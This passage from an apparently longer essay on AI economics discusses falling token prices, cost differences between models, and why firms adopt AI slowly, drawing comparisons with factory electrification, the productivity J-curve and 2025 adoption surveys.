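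In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Its researchers tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, across all models and all settings for how long a model works. Zhu's figures cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest on this measure, so they cannot disprove the estimate. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months gets something like Epoch's rate, while Zhu's index measures prices across the whole range on sale, where most models are far from the cheapest for what they do.

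The cost of the same work varies widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested many models on the same data-analysis tasks using the same basic program, and a run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model, a ratio of 154. The cheaper models do not do the tasks as well, but companies seem to be choosing them more often. The effective price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68, according to records from the spending platform Ramp (Fortune, 2026). Frontier models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. Total spending still rose. One economist compared this to coal, whose consumption grew after better steam engines needed less of it for each job (Rogelberg, 2026).

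Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the bills are rising because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that the best models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, and that this percentage has not risen. Epoch AI also accepts that harder tasks often need more steps.

The 3 percent doesn't include the cost of having a person check which half of the attempts succeeded. Suppose each check costs 20 percent of what it would cost a person to do the job. An attempt and its check then cost 23 percent, and since two attempts are needed on average, the total is 46 percent. Even if the computing were free, the total would be 40 percent, so cheaper tokens would make little difference to what the firm pays.

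### One model for many jobs

Before language models, an AI product usually did one job, and somebody had to gather data for that job. LeCun's digit reader learned from 7,291 labelled images and could read only digits. DEC needed a permanent staff to keep XCON's rules up to date. Ouyang's contractors labelled about 46,000 prompts, and the resulting model wrote stories, answered questions, suggested ideas, summarised documents and rewrote drafts.

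InstructGPT could also do things that its contractors had hardly shown it. More than 96 percent of the prompts were in English and very few concerned programming, yet it could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting. The abilities came from pre-training on a large part of the web, and the contractors mostly taught the model when to use them. This is the strongest reason to credit computing power for the events of 2022, because it made possible the range of things that ChatGPT could do, even though it did not determine the date.

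Customers wanted that range. Contractors who sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers found that 46 percent asked for a piece of writing, 11 percent for ideas, and only 3.5 percent for classification, the kind of job that the digit reader did. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-3, each on a large collection of academic language tasks with written instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions in 78 and 79 percent of comparisons. Academics had mostly collected tasks that a computer can mark automatically, unlike most of the customers' requests.

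Suppose a company wants a program to sort customer letters, saving 50 cents of a clerk's time on each. If collecting examples and training a special-purpose program costs $50,000, the project breaks even after 100,000 letters. If an employee can write and test instructions for a general model for $500, it breaks even after about 1,000. At 500 tokens a letter, sorting 10,000 letters would have cost $100 at November 2022 prices. For short jobs like this, the saving came from not having to build a special-purpose program, and tokens were already cheap enough.

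This makes a very large number of small jobs worth automating, most of them unknown to AI companies. Expert-system shells offered something similar in the 1980s, with one engine for many subjects, but the customer still had to supply the knowledge. A language model comes with a good deal of knowledge, but seldom the company's own, such as which customers have special terms or which of five database columns counts as revenue. Firms now write such definitions down for their AI programs, as knowledge engineers once did for expert systems. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, adding a layer of these definitions raised the cost of a task by 10 to 90 percent, depending on the group of models.

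### Electric motors and the lag inside firms

Individuals could start using ChatGPT in a minute, but firms have found it much harder to get measurable benefits. The economic historian Paul David studied a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he used the history of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened around 1881. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about twenty more years to reach half.

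A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Every shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the engine, and buildings had several storeys to keep the shafts short. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

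The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one line without stopping the others. This required a new factory, so owners whose old ones still ran well had no reason to hurry. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn to design such plants. Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David estimated statistically that the spread of these smaller motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

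*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains the delay more generally. A technology with many uses needs other investments, such as new procedures and retrained staff, which accountants mostly do not record as investments. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. When the firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten are making something valuable. Three years later the firm makes 120 units with the same 100 workers, and measured productivity looks better than it should because the redesign was never counted as an investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

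The three economists applied this to computers and software and estimated that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures. They inferred the size of the hidden investment partly from the stock-market value of firms that spent heavily on technology. If investors had overvalued those firms, the estimate is too high.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that current AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. Adoption is slow because people and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The paper also warns against measuring adoption by the number of users. A survey it cites found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only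 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Comparisons with the early spread of personal computers also make AI adoption look faster than it is, because computers were expensive and chatbots are free to try.

### The figures for 2025

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of firms. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share jumped to about 18 percent. Most of that increase came from the new wording, which also counts firms that use AI only for work such as accounting. If the share rose from 18 percent by six percentage points a year, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's release.

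That would be much faster than electric motors, but the comparison is loose. David's figures measure the share of factory power that came from electricity, while the Census figure counts a firm that uses AI once in two weeks the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it, and a small shop the same as a bank. Most American firms do not yet report using AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than the figure of 100 million users in two months does.

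*The state of AI in 2025*, a McKinsey survey of managers and other staff, reported much wider use. In all, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefit.

The J-curve predicts wide use with little effect on profits in the early years, but the same pattern would appear if the tools were not worth much, so the survey results fit both explanations. Profit is also a poor measure of the tools' value, because if every competitor saves the same amount, customers may get the benefit as lower prices. The J-curve idea of Brynjolfsson and his co-authors can be tested only when some firms have finished reorganising and others have not.

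A large gain in one task can become a much smaller gain for the firm. At a hypothetical software company, writing code takes 36 percent of the time spent on each release, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval take the other 64 percent. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so the company can release only 30 percent more software. Even if code took no time to write, releases would rise by only 56 percent.

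A factory owner who connected an electric motor to the old shafts had similarly improved one part of the work and left the rest alone. To gain more, the software company would have to change how it reviews, tests and approves its programs. Factories took decades to make that kind of change.
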